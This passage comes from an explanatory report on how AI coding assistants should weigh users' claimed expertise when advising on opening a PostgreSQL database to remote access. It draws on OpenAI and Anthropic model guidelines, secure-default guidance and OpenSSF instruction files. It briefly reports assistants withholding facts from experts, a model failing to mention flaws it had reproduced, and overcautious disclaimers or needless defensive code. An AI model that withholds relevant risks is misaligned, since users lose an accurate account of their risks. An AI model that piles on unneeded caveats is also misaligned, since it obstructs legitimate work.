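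Users can also give wrong answers about their situation. "It's only a test machine" is as easy to claim as "I'm an administrator", though it is easier to check. A true answer can also become false later, since a database that holds made-up bookings in March may hold real ones in April, and PostgreSQL will keep accepting the same connections. If the assistant opens a test database to any address, it should include the command that undoes this and tell the owner to run it before adding real data.

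Every question also delays the answer. For the booking website, the assistant can recommend the narrow setting without asking anything, because the owner has already described an app on another server. It can leave a placeholder in the command for the app's address and explain how to find it. Questions are worth the delay if the user wants something broader or if the narrow setting does not fit. For instance, a developer who connects from cafés has no fixed address to enter. The assistant could recommend that this developer use an SSH tunnel, which carries database traffic through the server's encrypted remote login and keeps the database port closed to everyone else.

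### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The rules described here come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but describe no changes about expertise. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which might help a user who believes that an app can connect only if the database is open to everyone.

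OpenAI tells its assistants that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. A user who writes "db wont connect pls help" should therefore learn the same facts about open ports as one who asks about "remote PostgreSQL access". Yousefi and colleagues collected answers about quitting smoking and found that most models gave experts fewer facts, which suggests that current assistants do not always follow this principle.

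OpenAI's rule on honesty matters more for warnings. Under it, assistants should disclose possible side effects of their advice, particularly those that the request did not clearly imply. A developer or user can explicitly switch this rule off, but OpenAI says it "cannot be overridden implicitly". This seems to mean that an assistant should still tell a user who merely sounds like an administrator that a command opens the database to everyone. Users can, however, change the assistant's tone implicitly through the way they write.

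OpenAI also wants its assistants to avoid excessive disclaimers, partly because users may find them condescending. In its release notes, it ranks guidelines like this one below user-level rules such as the one on honesty. So if avoiding disclaimers conflicts with honesty, the assistant should mention the side effect, preferably in one sentence.

User complaints can lead developers to reduce warnings. OpenAI said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats in direct response to user feedback. A user who has never had a database stolen may well consider a warning about an open database unnecessary too. Researchers could rerun tests of unprompted warnings after each such update to see whether the assistant still gives the useful ones.

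OpenAI's position on clarifying questions is close to the situation policy. It says the assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be worse than the inconvenience of asking. If the user's plan seems to conflict with their longer-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. So an owner who understands the danger and still wants the database open should probably get the command.

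Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives similar weight to users' choices. Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", offer information that fits their specific situation, and avoid "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way.

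Anthropic limits this right to decisions within the user's "own life and purview". Decisions about an owner's test records clearly qualify, but decisions about customers' booking details are a less clear fit. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, and its general advice leaves Claude to weigh the owner's wishes against the customers' interests.

Claude should also mention problems the user did not ask about. Anthropic reasons that someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, it should mention a default password in a file the owner pasted for another purpose. Claude may not always do this in practice, since Claude Opus 5.5 rarely mentioned the memory flaws it had reproduced in Sun and colleagues' tests.

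Unless the context suggests otherwise, Anthropic wants Claude to treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. That is a sensible starting point for setup advice, since a member of the public is more likely to be a novice than a database administrator. A company that builds a product on Claude can provide better evidence of its users' expertise than a guess from one question. For instance, a hosting firm might tell Claude that only the firm's own engineers can log in.

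#### When nobody can read a warning

Some assistants pass their output directly to another program, where a warning would cause an error. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for small additions to a piece of code and wants only the code back. The code probably contains a bug, and the correct response leaves it there without comment. If a person makes nearly the same request in a chat, the assistant should make the additions and point out the bug.

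Avoiding silent changes is reasonable when an assistant edits existing code, because they could break something. But it makes the choice of settings more important when the assistant writes a new infrastructure file. If no one will see a warning that the file opens a database to any address, the file should allow connections only from the app's address.

In September 2025, OpenAI added principles telling agents to prefer reversible actions and to disclose irreversible ones. Opening a database can cause irreversible harm even though it looks reversible. The agent can close the database with one command, but it can't undo the harm if a stranger copies the customer records in the meantime.

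### Secure defaults and standing instructions

Public bodies such as CISA and ENISA call for products to ship with secure defaults, which are the same for every user regardless of expertise. PostgreSQL, for instance, accepts only local connections by default, and this protects everyone who installs it.

Secure defaults apply to the product as delivered, but the booking website's owner is asking how to change it. An assistant could still follow ENISA's advice on weakening a protection by recommending the narrow setting first, explaining the danger if the owner wanted a broader one, and including the command that restores the original setting. This leaves the choice with the user, which is compatible with what OpenAI and Anthropic say about autonomy.

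Developers can build a uniform policy into a coding assistant through standing instructions, a text file that the tool reads with every request. OpenSSF published a guide to writing them in August 2025. Its sample instructions call for safe defaults, least privilege, restricting access to resources in infrastructure files, and avoiding running containers as the administrator. They also forbid suggesting that the user turn off certain protections, such as checks on data the program loads. None of these instructions depends on the user's expertise.

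However, OpenSSF advises developers to copy only the relevant parts of the sample, because irrelevant instructions make the assistant more likely to add unnecessary or incorrect code to guard against attacks that cannot happen. A good instruction file therefore depends on the project, so this approach includes some of the situation policy. For the booking website, the file could include a line allowing only the app server to connect to the database. A concrete instruction like this would probably help more than a general reminder about security, judging by the tests on Terraform files and program code.

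OpenSSF also recommends asking the assistant to look for problems in its answer and then improve it. It does not generally recommend telling the assistant to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this often gave poor or worse results. The guide draws on expert opinion as well as research, and OpenSSF encourages users to experiment.

### Results that would change the choice

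The strongest case at present is for a mixed approach. By default, the assistant would give everyone the same narrow setting and a short warning. It would tailor its explanation to the user's stated wishes and ask about the machine before providing anything broader. The public bodies support the uniform setting, Park and colleagues' results support the tailored explanation, and NYU's researchers support asking about the situation. None of them argues that people should get a looser setting because they sound experienced.

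The case for asking questions would weaken if novices usually answered them wrong. Researchers could ask several hundred people whether strangers can reach their databases and then, with their permission, try to connect from outside. If many owners of open databases said "no", assistants would do better to keep recommending the narrow setting whatever the user said about the machine.

Giving everyone the narrow setting could also fail. An owner who enters the wrong address will see a connection error and may then open the database to everyone. A trial could randomly assign novices to the three policies, let them continue until the app connected or they gave up, and inspect the databases a month later. If the narrow setting left as many databases open as the broad command did, the assistant's help with the next error would matter more than its first recommendation.

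Only evidence from experts' own machines could support a looser setting for experts. Researchers could give administrators the command that admits any address and check how many narrowed it or had another firewall in place. Even if nearly all of them did, an assistant would still need to recognise administrators reliably, misjudging no more than about four users in 1,000 under the invented figures above.
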